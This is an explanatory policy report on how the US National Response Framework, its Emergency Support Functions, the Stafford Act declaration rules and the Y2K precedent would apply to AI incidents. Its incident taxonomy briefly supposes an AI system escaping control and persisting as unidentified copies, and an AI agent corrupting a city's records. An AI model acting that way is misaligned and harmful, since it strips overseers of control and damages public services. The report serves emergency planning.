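# AI Incidents and the US National Response Framework

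## How the United States plans for disasters of every kind

The National Response Framework (NRF) is the US government's guide to handling disasters and emergencies of every kind, from a chemical spill in one town to a hurricane that crosses several states. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), publishes the framework and coordinates much of the federal help provided under it. More detailed plans under the framework cover particular agencies and hazards. A separate law, the Stafford Act, lets the President release federal disaster aid.

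This system was developed for storms, fires, floods and attacks. None of the framework's hazard plans is about AI incidents, meaning events in which the use, failure or uncontrolled action of an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. Whether the country needs such a plan depends on how much of the existing system would work for an AI incident without one.

### Why one system covers everything

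All-hazards planning means preparing one set of response functions for every emergency, whatever its cause, and writing special plans only where a hazard needs them. A family whose house is gone needs shelter, and a hospital that has lost power needs generators and fuel, whether the damage came from wind, fire or a bomb. A government with a separate organization for each hazard would pay for the same trucks, warehouses and radio networks several times over. It would also have nothing ready for a hazard nobody had predicted, which is the more important drawback for AI.

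The Congressional Research Service, in *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), traces planning for every kind of disaster to 1979. The federal government had given disaster aid since the early 1800s, at first case by case and from 1950 under a general law, but no single body coordinated it. In 1977 the National Governors' Association asked the President to put preparedness and relief for both natural and man-made disasters into one office. President Carter's reorganization plan created FEMA, which opened on April 1, 1979. An executive order that July made the agency responsible for both emergency management and civil defense (the protection of civilians in war), so the same agency prepared for hurricanes and nuclear attack.

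FEMA owns few of the resources needed in a disaster. The Congressional Research Service compares it to a "concierge" for federal resources. Most of the engineers, doctors and firefighters work for other agencies, and FEMA's skill is in getting them to the right place. It is uncertain how widely FEMA will continue to do this, because its administrator issued a memorandum in September 2026 that in effect redefined "emergency management" (Gardner, *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, 2026).

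### How the documents fit together

The National Preparedness Goal is the top-level document, and it states what it means for the country to be ready. Stienstra's *National Preparedness* recounts that Congress told the President to build a stronger preparedness system after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and that President Obama established the Goal by a directive in 2011. The Goal divides the work into five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Each area has its own framework, according to FEMA's *National Planning Frameworks*. The National Response Framework (NRF) covers response. FEMA first released it in 2008, before the Goal existed, as the successor to two earlier federal plans.

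The fourth edition of the National Response Framework, published in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, would govern the response to an AI emergency today. FEMA has not published a fifth edition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry, *National Response Framework*, still listed the fourth in mid-2026.

FEMA (2019) said the fourth edition drew on lessons from the hurricanes and wildfires of 2017. One change was a focus on "community lifelines", the services that keep critical government and business functions running and are essential to health, safety or economic security. Examples include energy, communications and medical care, but AI services have no lifeline of their own. Responders now aim first to stabilize the lifelines quickly. This is a clear example of all-hazards planning, because responders judge success by whether the services are working, regardless of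 what disrupted them.

The Federal Interagency Operational Plan (FIOP) sits below the framework and explains how federal agencies carry it out together. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) merged the plans for response and recovery, which had proved hard to keep apart. The 2011 directive requires every federal agency to write operational plans that support the FIOP. The FIOP is a strategic plan that covers who coordinates with whom, and responders plan the tactics for a given incident at the time. FEMA is to review the FIOP every four years, so the next review is due in 2027.

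An annex is a plan attached to a more general one. The FIOP has seven functional annexes, on subjects such as logistics and public warning, which apply to any incident. It also has incident annexes, each of which sets out how the response changes for one kind of hazard. In 2023 there were five:

- food and agriculture
- biological incidents
- power outages
- nuclear and radiological incidents
- oil and chemical incidents

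Cyber incidents have their own federal plan. Under FEMA's test, a hazard should have its own annex only if the response requires "additional information not addressed by this FIOP" (Federal Interagency Operational Plan). An ordinary windstorm does not meet this test, but a radioactive plume clearly does, because a shelter manager has to know about contamination before opening the doors.

### The fifteen Emergency Support Functions

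The framework sorts federal help into Emergency Support Functions (ESFs). Each ESF groups the agencies that can provide one type of help under a coordinating agency, so a governor who needs generators does not have to know which department owns them. The table follows FEMA's training page *Emergency Support Functions*, except that it lists the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, as the coordinating agency for ESF #2. The page still lists the National Communications System, which President Obama dissolved in 2012.

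| ESF | Coordinating agency | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transportation | Department of Transportation | Transport networks, airspace, movement restrictions |
| 2. Communications | CISA | Telecommunications repair, recovery of systems from cyberattack |
| 3. Public works and engineering | Army Corps of Engineers | Emergency repair of infrastructure |
| 4. Firefighting | Forest Service; US Fire Administration | Wildland, rural and urban fires |
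| 5. Information and planning | FEMA | Shared information and incident plans |
| 6. Mass care and housing | FEMA | Shelter, emergency aid, human services |
| 7. Logistics | General Services Administration; FEMA | Supplies, space, contracts |
| 8. Public health and medical | Department of Health and Human Services | Extra medical capacity, mass fatalities |
| 9. Search and rescue | FEMA | Collapsed buildings, land and water rescue |
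| 10. Oil and hazardous materials | Environmental Protection Agency | Assessment and cleanup |
| 11. Agriculture and natural resources | Department of Agriculture | Food supply, animal and plant disease |
| 12. Energy | Department of Energy | Damage assessment and restoration |
| 13. Public safety and security | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Security, traffic and crowd control |
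| 14. Cross-sector business and infrastructure | CISA | Help between industries, supply chains |
| 15. External affairs | DHS | Public information, contact with Congress and states |

FEMA's descriptions of the Emergency Support Functions (ESFs) don't mention AI, but two of the functions cover related work. ESF #2 includes protecting and restoring national information technology, and helps stabilize systems after a cyberattack. ESF #14, which FEMA added in 2019, connects companies that own infrastructure with one another and with the government to keep a failure in one industry from spreading to others. It is based on the premise that owners have "primary responsibility for managing their systems in emergencies" and know those systems best. If the same premise were applied to a large AI model, the company that runs the model would be the first to respond.

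Under the framework's energy function, the Department of Energy restores power and also supplies technical expertise in incidents that involve nuclear material. This is a useful precedent because it shows that the framework can add expertise in a particular hazard to an existing function. No function has a similar duty to supply people who understand AI models.

### Who acts first, and with what powers

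Emergency managers say, and the Congressional Research Service repeats, that disaster responses are "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported." In an ordinary disaster, the fire chief or another local official generally takes command at the scene. If the town runs short of people or equipment, the state helps, and the governor can ask other states for help through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, a mutual-aid agreement. The governor can also ask the federal government for help without first exhausting help from other states. Federal, state and sometimes private-sector leaders then form a Unified Coordination Group, usually in a temporary field office, and match federal resources to the state's objectives.

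The order of the levels of government is settled, though the wording used to describe it is changing slightly. In June 2026 FEMA's acting head, Robert Fenton, preferred the phrase "state-led". The Congressional Research Service quotes his remark in a report on what individual states can do for themselves.

This sequence assumes that a disaster happens in a particular place. An AI company's failure could reach users in fifty states within the same minute, and no mayor would have a disaster site to manage. The FIOP allows for this by also covering operations that the federal government has authority to conduct directly, but those are the exception. Most of the coordinating structure exists to answer a governor's request.

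FEMA's *The National Response Framework* states that the framework "is always in effect", and officials can use parts of it before or after an event. They don't need a presidential declaration to do so. NOAA, the federal oceans and weather agency, quotes the framework's provision that agencies may activate Emergency Support Functions (ESFs) to support whichever agency leads a response outside the Stafford Act. A federal team could therefore start work on an AI incident on the first day, before officials had agreed on how to classify it.

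The framework cannot give a Unified Coordination Group new legal powers. Each agency acts within the authority that Congress or the President has already given it, and no one in the group can give orders outside his or her own chain of command. An official who wanted to make a company shut down a model or a data center would need a statute that grants that power. Without a Stafford declaration, FEMA explains, agencies can activate the coordination center and the ESFs "on a reimbursable basis", which in practice means that the agency asking for help must have funds to pay for it. The response to an AI emergency therefore depends heavily on whether the event fits the Stafford Act's definitions and, if it does not, which agency leads.

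### Four kinds of AI incident

"AI incident" is too broad a term to test a disaster plan against. Four kinds of event make different demands on the system.

The most familiar kind of AI incident is the failure of a system that runs a physical service. For example, software balancing a regional power grid could miscalculate demand and trip the lines, or a program controlling a water plant could add the wrong chemical. The result would be a blackout or unsafe water, and the framework's emergency support functions for energy, public works and health have handled both before. Engineers can often switch to manual control if enough of them still know how to use it.

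When a shared AI service goes down, thousands of organizations can lose it at once, including hospitals, banks and emergency call centers, even though nothing is physically damaged. Each might be able to solve its own small problem, but the outage is dangerous because so many connected organizations are affected together. Federal agencies can help customers cope, but only the provider can restore the service. If emergency managers use the same service for their own work, the outage also weakens the response. FEMA already tells planners to keep several layers of backup for communications and public warnings, and the same practice would help with AI outages.

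In cases of deliberate misuse, someone uses AI to cause harm, such as by breaking into a utility or helping to make a pathogen. The FIOP has provisions for crimes that are also disasters. Its planners assume that any intentional incident will bring a criminal investigation, which will affect the relief work, and they treat suspected terrorism as terrorism until the Attorney General decides otherwise. In many such cases, the AI would matter more to investigators than to relief workers.

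The last kind is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. Unlike a hurricane, a system still running on computers that nobody has identified could disrupt a service again after responders restore it. Most ESFs do consequence management, which means dealing with an incident's effects on people and services. A few also deal with the source, as when firefighters put out a fire or Environmental Protection Agency teams clean up a spill. ESF #2 might do part of this for a runaway AI system by helping to clear it from the networks it had entered, but the framework does not assign anyone to find and stop every copy.

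Real events may be hard to categorize, especially in the first hours. A faulty control program, an attacker or an AI system acting on its own could cause a blackout, and utility crews would see the same substation outage in each case. The FIOP assumes that responders will have incomplete information, so a plan that worked only after someone had correctly identified the kind of incident would be of little use.

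### Does the cause matter if the effects are familiar?

Under the all-hazards approach, the cause of a disaster mostly does not change the response. A dialysis patient in a blackout needs a working machine that night, before anyone explains why the grid failed. If AI incidents harm people only through blackouts, disease, broken communications and similar events, the framework's fifteen Emergency Support Functions already cover much of the work. A separate AI plan could then do harm by creating a second chain of coordination alongside the existing one.

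Yet in several places the system treats disasters differently depending on their cause. The Stafford Act limits the larger of its two types of declaration to certain kinds of event. The choice of lead agency can depend on the type of incident, and a suspected crime brings in the FBI. The incident annexes exist because food contamination, pathogens, long blackouts, radiation and chemicals each require responders to know something that general plans leave out. An AI annex would be justified if responders could not act safely without knowing whether a model caused the failure, who could shut it down, and whether it was still running elsewhere.

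## Which emergencies the Stafford Act covers

Under the Stafford Act, the President can release federal disaster aid by declaring a "major disaster" or an "emergency", each of which allows different kinds of help. A third declaration covers only wildfires. Without a declaration, federal agencies can still coordinate a response to an AI incident, but they cannot draw on the Disaster Relief Fund, FEMA's main account for response and recovery.

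### The two definitions

The definition of a major disaster in the U.S. Code's *Disaster Relief* (2020) covers "any natural catastrophe", with thirteen examples from hurricanes to droughts, and, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". A fire that destroys a power station therefore meets this part of the definition whether lightning, an arsonist or a faulty program started it. The event must happen in the United States, but the wording doesn't require the cause to be there, so a fire started by a program running on servers abroad would also count.

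The definition also requires the event to cause damage that the President judges to be "of sufficient severity and magnitude" to warrant major disaster aid. That aid supplements what states, local governments and relief organizations can do on their own.

The Stafford Act's definition of an emergency doesn't list specific events. It covers "any occasion or instance" in which the President decides that states and localities need federal help to save lives and protect property, public health and safety, or "to lessen or avert the threat of ...". The second purpose allows the President to act before any damage occurs. Puerto Rico, for example, received an emergency declaration on September 18, 2017, two days before Hurricane Maria made landfall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2023).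 The same clause would matter for an AI system that was out of control but had not yet hurt anyone.

The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) describes three ways to read the major disaster list. A strict reading covers only the listed events, while a loose reading treats them all as examples. A mixed reading treats the natural catastrophes as examples but limits human-caused events to fires, floods and explosions. The mixed reading fits the grammar best, because the word "including" introduces the natural events and nothing similar precedes the other three. It also fits most of what Presidents have done since 1988.

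### Why Congress removed "other catastrophe"

The two definitions used to be much closer. The Disaster Relief Act of 1974 gave both the same list of events, ending with "or other catastrophe". President Carter used that phrase broadly. In August 1978 he declared an emergency at Love Canal, a New York neighborhood built beside and over an old chemical dump, after record rainfall exposed waste drums and residents found noxious pools in their yards and basements. In May 1980 he declared another in Florida during the Mariel boatlift, when thousands of vessels carried refugees from Cuba. FEMA set up a federal center to process the arrivals.

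Both decisions caused controversy, which a bill to amend the law sought to resolve. Lowell Dodge of the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, told a Senate hearing that the bill would limit major disasters to natural ones, in testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The President could still declare an emergency for any type of catastrophe, including "social, economic, or other manmade phenomena".

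Congress passed a version of this in November 1988, in the same law that gave the Stafford Act its name. The law removed "other catastrophe" from the major disaster definition but kept fires, floods and explosions of any cause. It removed the whole list of events from the emergency definition. The Senate report on the bill said that non-natural events had strained programs meant for natural ones, and that the 1974 law offered no means of dealing with "the occasionally catastrophic consequences of social, economic, or political activity". The failure of a widely used AI service would fit that description. Congress deliberately kept this sort of event out of the major disaster program and left it to the smaller emergency program, though it was not thinking about software.

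### What Presidents have declared and refused

The first hard case came four months later, on March 24, 1989, when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Alaska asked for help, but President George H. W. Bush refused to declare an emergency. John Devens, the mayor of Valdez, told a House subcommittee that officials had ruled out a declaration because the disaster was man-made. That would have been a sound reason to refuse a major disaster declaration, but it was a poor reason to refuse an emergency declaration, since Congress had just removed any requirement about cause from the definition of an emergency. If Devens's account is right, officials read the new law more narrowly than its words required.

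The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is a closer parallel to an AI failure because it involved a contaminated public service and no blast or storm. Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration in January 2016. FEMA replied that the event did not meet the definition because it was neither a natural disaster nor the result of a fire, flood or explosion. Snyder appealed, arguing that contaminants had in effect "flooded" the city's pipes and that lead gets into water by a natural process. The appeal failed, though President Obama did declare an emergency. A governor who argued that corrupted data was a flood would probably also be refused a major disaster declaration.

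The Oklahoma City bombing qualified as a major disaster under the Stafford Act because the statute covers explosions of any cause. President Clinton declared an emergency on April 19, 1995, the day the bomb destroyed much of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building, and federal search and rescue teams began to arrive that afternoon. A week later, at the governor's request, he declared a major disaster, which released money for crisis counseling. The legal basis for that second declaration would have been much weaker if the attacker had killed the same number of people with gas.

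But an explosion does not guarantee a declaration. TWA Flight 800 blew up off Long Island on July 17, 1996, when fuel vapor ignited in a wing tank, killing all 230 people aboard. New York asked for a major disaster declaration that December, and Clinton refused. The Congressional Research Service does not give a reason, but it was probably that the explosion destroyed a private aircraft over the sea and left the state with little public property to rebuild.

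Deaths do not guarantee a declaration either. A heat wave and drought in the summer of 1980 killed more than a thousand people, and President Carter refused Missouri's request for a major disaster declaration even under the older, wider definition. After a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, Florida asked for an emergency declaration and $5 million. FEMA refused, explaining that the state had not shown that the response was beyond its own capability or named any direct federal help it needed to save lives or protect property. A governor whose state had lost access to an AI service would find it hard to meet those requirements.

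The Stafford Act was used most widely for COVID-19. In 2020 every state, the District of Columbia, the territories and some tribes received major disaster declarations for the pandemic, although disease is not among the act's thirteen examples of a natural catastrophe. The declarations make sense only if "any natural catastrophe" includes events beyond those examples. They did not change the act's limit on human-caused events.

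Presidents have also declared emergencies after technical failures. New York received a declaration after the Northeast blackout of August 2003, which a software fault in an Ohio utility's alarm system helped cause. Massachusetts received one after a water main broke in 2010. No one had to show that a natural event or an enemy attack had caused the failure, so the use of AI in a failed system should not in itself prevent an emergency declaration.

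### Who may ask, and when the President can act alone

Normally, only a governor or the chief executive of a tribal nation can ask for a declaration. A mayor, a hospital or an AI company would have to persuade one of them to apply. Under the U.S. Code, a governor requesting an emergency declaration must find that an effective response is beyond the capability of the state and its local governments. The governor must also put the state's emergency plan into effect, describe the resources already in use, and define the federal aid required.

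A request for a major disaster declaration needs more evidence than an emergency request. Local, state and FEMA officials usually inspect the damage together, which can take weeks. The governor generally has thirty days from the incident to apply. FEMA then makes a recommendation, and the President alone decides. FEMA can waive the joint inspection after an unusually severe event. Emergency requests don't require the inspection, which would help in an AI incident whose costs nobody could yet measure.

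Section 501(b) of the act lets the President declare an emergency without any request when the federal government has the main responsibility for the response because the emergency involves a subject over which the United States has "exclusive or preeminent responsibility and authority". The President must consult the governors of affected states if practicable, but does not need their consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any party may bring such a situation to officials' attention, so a federal agency or an AI company could start the process.

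Presidents have rarely used this power. They used it after the Oklahoma City bombing, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001 and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Each event involved federal property or a federal activity. In March 2020, President Trump used it to declare a nationwide emergency over COVID-19. That declaration is the most useful precedent for an AI incident that reached all fifty states at once.

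There is little doubt that an attack on a military network would be a federal responsibility, but a failure at a private AI company is a less clear case. For a commercial service, a President would have to point to some federal role, such as national security or the defense of federal systems. In its discussion of terrorism, the Congressional Research Service notes the argument that section 501(b) does not suit incidents in a business setting, and the opposite view that every act of terrorism is a federal responsibility wherever it happens. The second argument would not apply to an accidental AI failure. Section 501(b) also covers only emergencies, and a major disaster declaration always needs a request.

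### What each declaration pays for

The table compares the main forms of aid, based on *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026) and the Congressional Research Service's work on terrorism.

| Aid | Emergency | Major disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Debris removal and emergency protective measures | Yes | Yes |
| Repair of public and eligible nonprofit facilities | No | Yes |
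| Grants to households for housing and other needs | Possible, but rare | Yes, if the President authorizes them |
| Crisis counseling | Possible | Yes, if the President authorizes it |
| Unemployment aid, legal services and case management | No | Yes, if the President authorizes them |
| Grants to reduce future damage | No | Yes, if the President authorizes them |
| Small Business Administration disaster loans | Usually for private nonprofits only | Also for households and businesses, if the declaration includes aid to individuals |

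"Emergency protective measures" include police overtime, search and rescue, shelters, and emergency food and water. In principle, both nonprofit and public hospitals could recover some of their costs. Household grants are much less common under an emergency declaration. Only 18 of the 281 emergencies that Presidents declared from 1990 to 2015 included aid to individuals. Since October 1, 2026, the maximum grant has been $46,400 for housing and another $46,400 for other needs, according to PRIA's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026), a summary of federal notices.

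An emergency declaration also lets the President direct any federal agency to support state and local efforts, with or without repayment. The agencies can give technical advice on keeping essential services running, issue warnings, help distribute food and medicine, and help control immediate threats to public health and safety. The President could therefore send government computer specialists to an affected emergency call center, but they would gain no new powers over the company whose model had failed.

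The federal government pays at least 75% of eligible emergency costs. Section 503 of the act sets an initial limit of $5 million for each emergency. The President can exceed it after finding that people or property remain at immediate risk, that more aid is needed at once, and that it will not otherwise arrive in time. The President must then report to Congress. In practice, the limit has not restricted spending much. FEMA put its total spending at about $6.6 million for the emergency declared after the Boston Marathon bombing, and at $89 million for the one declared in New Jersey after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

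Businesses get very little from FEMA under either declaration, because its aid goes to governments, certain nonprofits and households. A company's usual source of help is a loan from the Small Business Administration (SBA), a separate federal agency. Some of these loans are available without a presidential declaration if a governor certifies that at least five small businesses have suffered substantial economic injury. They provide working capital until normal business resumes. After the Pulse shooting, five businesses received a total of $353,400 this way. Small firms that lost a shared AI service might find these loans easier to get than any aid under the Stafford Act.

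### Measuring damage per resident

An event can meet the definition of a major disaster and still be too small for federal aid. To judge whether a state needs help to repair public property, FEMA estimates the costs that its Public Assistance program would cover, mainly for clearing debris, emergency work, and uninsured damage to public and nonprofit buildings. It divides the total by the state's population and compares the result with the "per capita indicator", a fixed sum per resident that represents what a state should be able to pay on its own. PRIA gives the indicator as $2.01 for a state and $5.03 for a county since October 1, 2026. FEMA also sets a minimum of $1 million in damage, which it had never raised as of 2020 (FEMA 2020).

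In Delaware, for example, a severe winter storm in February 2026 caused $4,037,306 in eligible costs. Stienstra and colleagues divide this by the state's 989,948 residents to get $4.08 each, more than twice the indicator of $1.94 then in force. Kent and Sussex counties also exceeded the county indicator of $4.86, with $6.54 and $10.58 per resident. New Castle County, where most of the population lives, had $0.50. The governor asked for aid in March, and on May 29 President Trump declared a major disaster that gave public assistance to Kent and Sussex but not New Castle.

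At the current indicator of $2.01 per resident, Delaware would need about $1.99 million in eligible public costs. Suppose a faulty AI control program causes an explosion at a private chemical plant in the state. The owner and nearby businesses lose $500 million, and state and local agencies spend $1 million on the emergency. The explosion meets the definition of a major disaster, but FEMA doesn't count the private loss, about $505 per resident, toward the indicator. The public cost is $1.01 per resident, roughly half the indicator.

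The test is harder to meet in populous states. California, with about 39.5 million residents in the 2020 census, would need around $79 million in public costs to meet it. In 2013, tornadoes devastated several rural communities in Illinois, and the federal government refused aid because the damage was small relative to the state's population.

FEMA uses a different calculation to decide whether to recommend grants to households. It estimates the cost of the grants from losses such as uninsured damage to homes and belongings, then divides it by the state's taxable resources in millions of dollars. From 2008 to 2016, Presidents approved 85% of requests with a ratio above 25 and 10% of those below 10, although approval rates later rose. Flooding in Wisconsin in August 2025 had a ratio of 71.9, and the state received the aid. A digital outage that damaged no homes would have a ratio close to zero.

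These numbers guide FEMA's recommendation but do not bind the President. FEMA also considers insurance, local effects, other recent disasters and other sources of federal aid. Still, the state indicator used to be a good guide to the outcome. Of the 589 major disasters that Presidents declared between 2005 and 2014, 494 exceeded it. Since January 2025, states above the indicator have no longer consistently received declarations, and the administration is considering proposals that would reduce the number of declarations. After a major disaster declaration, FEMA uses a separate figure, the $189 per resident in its *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026), to decide whether to recommend raising the federal share of costs from the usual 75% to as much as 90%.

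FEMA applies no such formula to emergency requests.

### The four kinds of AI incident

The next table applies the statute and its precedents to the four kinds of AI incident: failure of a physical control system, loss of a shared service, deliberate misuse and loss of control. Some kinds have more than one row because the legal result depends on the incident's physical effects.

| AI incident | Likely result | Reason |
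|---|---|---|
| A control system fails and causes a fire, flood or explosion | Major disaster, if damage is large enough | The law covers these events whatever their cause |
| A control system fails and causes a blackout or unsafe water | Emergency only | New York in 2003 and Flint in 2016 received emergency declarations |
| A shared AI service goes down with no physical damage | Doubtful | States would have to show a danger to life, property or safety that they could not handle |
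| Someone uses AI to break into a utility and cut off its service | Emergency only, unless a fire, flood or explosion follows | A cyberattack is not a natural catastrophe |
| Someone uses AI to help make and release a pathogen | Emergency; major disaster doubtful | COVID-19 counted as a natural catastrophe, but a deliberate release might not |
| An AI system runs out of control | Emergency only, unless a fire, flood or explosion follows | The President can act to avert a catastrophe before damage occurs |

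The incidents in the first two rows could begin with the same software error. If a program opens the gates of a dam and floods a town, the town may get federal money to rebuild its roads and schools. If the program instead puts the wrong chemical into the water supply, the town may get bottled water and help with emergency costs, but no federal money under the act to replace its pipes. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that an explosion that killed 50 people could qualify as a major disaster, while a vehicle attack that killed 50 might not. It adds that a nerve gas attack or a cyberattack that caused no fire or explosion might not qualify either.

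Loss of a shared service is the hardest case because the harm might be purely financial for several days. A bank that cannot process loans loses money, but nobody needs rescue. If the same outage stopped ambulances from reaching patients, the argument for declaring an emergency would be strong. The governor would still have to identify useful work for federal agencies, such as sending staff, radios and medical supplies to the affected hospitals and call centers.

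The legal category of an engineered pandemic could depend on facts that scientists might take months to establish. Early in the outbreak, a President could reasonably treat it as a natural catastrophe, as in 2020. If investigators later traced the pathogen to a laboratory, a lawyer could argue that people had caused the event and that it was not a fire, flood or explosion. Supporters of a declaration could respond that infection spreads by natural means whoever released the pathogen. A President who wanted to help would probably accept that response, though it awkwardly resembles Snyder's argument about lead.

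### Whether the emergency category is wide enough

Arguably, these difficulties hardly matter, because the President can declare almost anything an emergency. The definition covers "any occasion or instance" and includes no list of causes or damage formula. Presidents have declared emergencies for Barack Obama's first inauguration and for a broken water main. If the act can be used for a large ceremony, the novelty of AI is unlikely to stop a President from using the act in a crisis. Congress would gain little by adding AI to the definition, and a detailed definition might become a new reason to refuse aid.

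The argument about eligibility is largely right. Its weakness is that a President can also use this discretion to refuse aid, as Alaska and Florida found. A state cannot count on aid that depends on one person's judgment, particularly in an event with no settled precedent. Governors might also hesitate to ask for aid if they could not tell whether the incident was beyond their own agencies' abilities, which may be much less obvious in a digital incident than in a flood.

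The more serious objection is that Stafford Act aid would help much less in some AI incidents than in others. Its programs are best at moving supplies, sheltering people and repairing public structures. Emergency aid would be as useful in an AI-caused blackout as in any other, but it would do much less for a city whose records an AI agent had corrupted, or for the private companies the city relied on. Emergency declarations do not cover permanent repairs, and FEMA does not compensate companies for lost business. A separate fund for significant cyber incidents fills part of this gap.

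These limits can reasonably be defended, especially for businesses such as banks and shops. The act exists to supplement overwhelmed states, and insurance, contracts and lawsuits already deal with many commercial losses. If taxpayers covered the losses from every failed AI service, companies would have less reason to keep a backup. This defense is weaker for hospitals and emergency call centers, where people could die before anyone settled a claim.

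Congress could expand emergency aid without changing either definition. The Congressional Research Service suggested this approach for terrorist attacks that cause many deaths but little physical damage, for example by offering crisis counseling and more SBA loans. Congress had already added crisis counseling to emergency aid in December 2022 by amending a few words. A similar amendment could let emergency aid pay to restore essential public computer systems, whatever caused them to fail.

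## The year 2000 computer problem: FEMA plans for a software failure

In 1999 FEMA's lawyers had to work out how the Stafford Act applied to a software fault. Many computers stored years as two digits and might malfunction on January 1, 2000, a problem usually called Y2K. FEMA kept its existing general disaster plan, the Federal Response Plan, and wrote a supplement to it. Because that plan was the forerunner of the National Response Framework, Y2K is a useful precedent for proposing an AI annex.

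### The two-digit fault

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by writing 1967 as "67". They expected owners to replace the machines and programs long before the century ended, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Two-digit years were still used after those machines were gone.

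A program that stored years as two digits might calculate a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1940, it would compute 99 minus 40 in 1999 and correctly get 59. A year later it would compute 0 minus 40 and get minus 40. Depending on how it used that number, the program might print a nonsensical letter, stop a pension or crash. Chips inside machinery could have the same fault, and the machinery's owners often didn't know which chips used dates.

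Officials worried more about many failures at once than about any single one. John Koskinen, who led the White House effort, explained why in his October 1998 testimony, which appears in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Emergency Planning for the Year 2000* (1999). A hurricane or blizzard is one localized problem, but Y2K could cause failures in many places at roughly the same time. One city might lose its power plant, water treatment and transportation together. Neighboring cities and states, which would normally send help, might need it themselves. "We are not going to be able to fly blankets to everyone," Koskinen warned, as quoted in Dorobek's *State, local governments warned they'll have to fend for themselves* (1999).

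The fault also threatened the responders' own equipment. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that a 911 call center could contain 50 vulnerable pieces of equipment. FEMA and an association of 911 officials surveyed 4,300 centers, but by April 1999 only 18% had replied, and only 16% of those said their systems were ready, according to Congress's audit agency (GAO, 1999). FEMA had confirmation from about 125 centers, or 3% of those surveyed, with less than nine months left. Most of the others that replied expected to finish in time.

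### A council that could only persuade

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order in February 1998, as Nextgov's *White House Turns Attention to Local Government Y2K Crisis; Forms Federal Council* (1998) reported. Koskinen chaired it, and more than 30 federal agencies sent representatives. The Council initially divided the economy and government into 34 sectors and gave each one a working group under a federal agency. The Department of Energy, for example, relied on the electricity industry's reliability council to survey the power companies.

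The Council had no authority to make companies report their progress, and many kept quiet because they feared lawsuits. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about Y2K. Industry groups could then collect more candid answers from their members and pass summaries to the government.

FEMA chaired the Emergency Services Working Group. Its other members were the Departments of Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Health and Human Services, Interior and Transportation, with the American Red Cross as an honorary member (FEMA). The group had to warn emergency services about the year 2000 problem, find out how ready they were, and press them to repair their systems. FEMA's Fire Administration was responsible for the fire services, and by March 1999 FEMA had contacted 32,000 fire departments. The Department of Justice handled the police side of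 the 911 system, and the Department of Transportation handled ambulances.

FEMA wrote an outline that states could use to assess their own readiness. FEMA's Kay Goss told the EIIP Virtual Forum (1998), an online discussion for emergency managers, that the agency's regional directors then completed the assessments with each state's emergency manager. FEMA also held ten regional workshops and published a planning guide for state and local officials.

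FEMA needed the Council's assessments before it could plan properly. In November 1998 Lacy Suiter, who ran its response and recovery work, complained that the agency was still waiting for them, according to Route Fifty's *FEMA calls on president's council for more help on 2000 preparations* (1998). Two months later FEMA reported that many states still had no Y2K contingency plan (Nextgov's *FEMA Embarks on Y2K Roadshow* (1999)). Some of those states intended to rely on their existing emergency plans. FEMA treated this as a shortcoming, but relying on existing plans was a fairly pure form of all-hazards planning, and FEMA itself was about to do something similar.

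### What the supplement changed

FEMA's *Federal Response Plan* (1999), the second edition, had twelve Emergency Support Functions and one incident annex, on terrorism. Twenty-seven federal departments and agencies, counting the Red Cross as one, had signed this general plan, which FEMA intended as a foundation for more detailed supplements.

In October 1998, Suiter told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that Y2K would have its own supplement. The following March, he told the House that the supplement would state what the federal government would do "in response to specific requests from the Governors" (House Committee on Government Reform, *Year 2000 Emergency Management*, 1999). In January 2000, he called it the "Y2K Operations Supplement" and said the federal preparations had been based on the Federal Response Plan (EIIP Virtual Forum, 2000).

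By Suiter's account, the supplement added detail to the general plan without changing its structure. Governors would still ask for help, and agencies would still provide it under FEMA's coordination. The bigger departures from normal practice were that FEMA opened its operations centers before anything had gone wrong and used a reporting system built specially for Y2K because the President would need more information than agencies usually supplied.

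FEMA also saw no need for new legal powers. In a memorandum to White House and budget office lawyers, FEMA (1999) advised that the President could declare an emergency over Y2K, but normally not a major disaster. The usual $5 million limit applied to each emergency separately, so 54 declarations, one for each state, the District of Columbia and three territories, could release $270 million before any of them required a report to Congress. None of the money could be spent on rebuilding computer systems damaged by the fault.

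FEMA's lawyers thought that, for Y2K, the President's power to declare an emergency without a governor's request would probably apply only to property that the federal government owned or leased. President Trump's nationwide emergency declaration for COVID-19 later went much further. The lawyers also advised against using the Defense Production Act to put federal orders for supplies ahead of other customers' orders, because this might disrupt the backup contracts that local emergency managers were counting on.

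In 1998, Suiter described two kinds of need to senators: technical support for the operators of failed systems, and emergency help for states and localities. FEMA took responsibility for the second and did not propose to repair the computers. Government Executive's *Senator* (1999) reported his testimony a year later that FEMA lacked "the authority or the technical expertise" to prevent or respond to computer disruptions. The systems' owners and their suppliers had to do that work. Today's federal cyber plan gives other agencies some technical duties that FEMA did not have in 1999.

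### What happened on January 1

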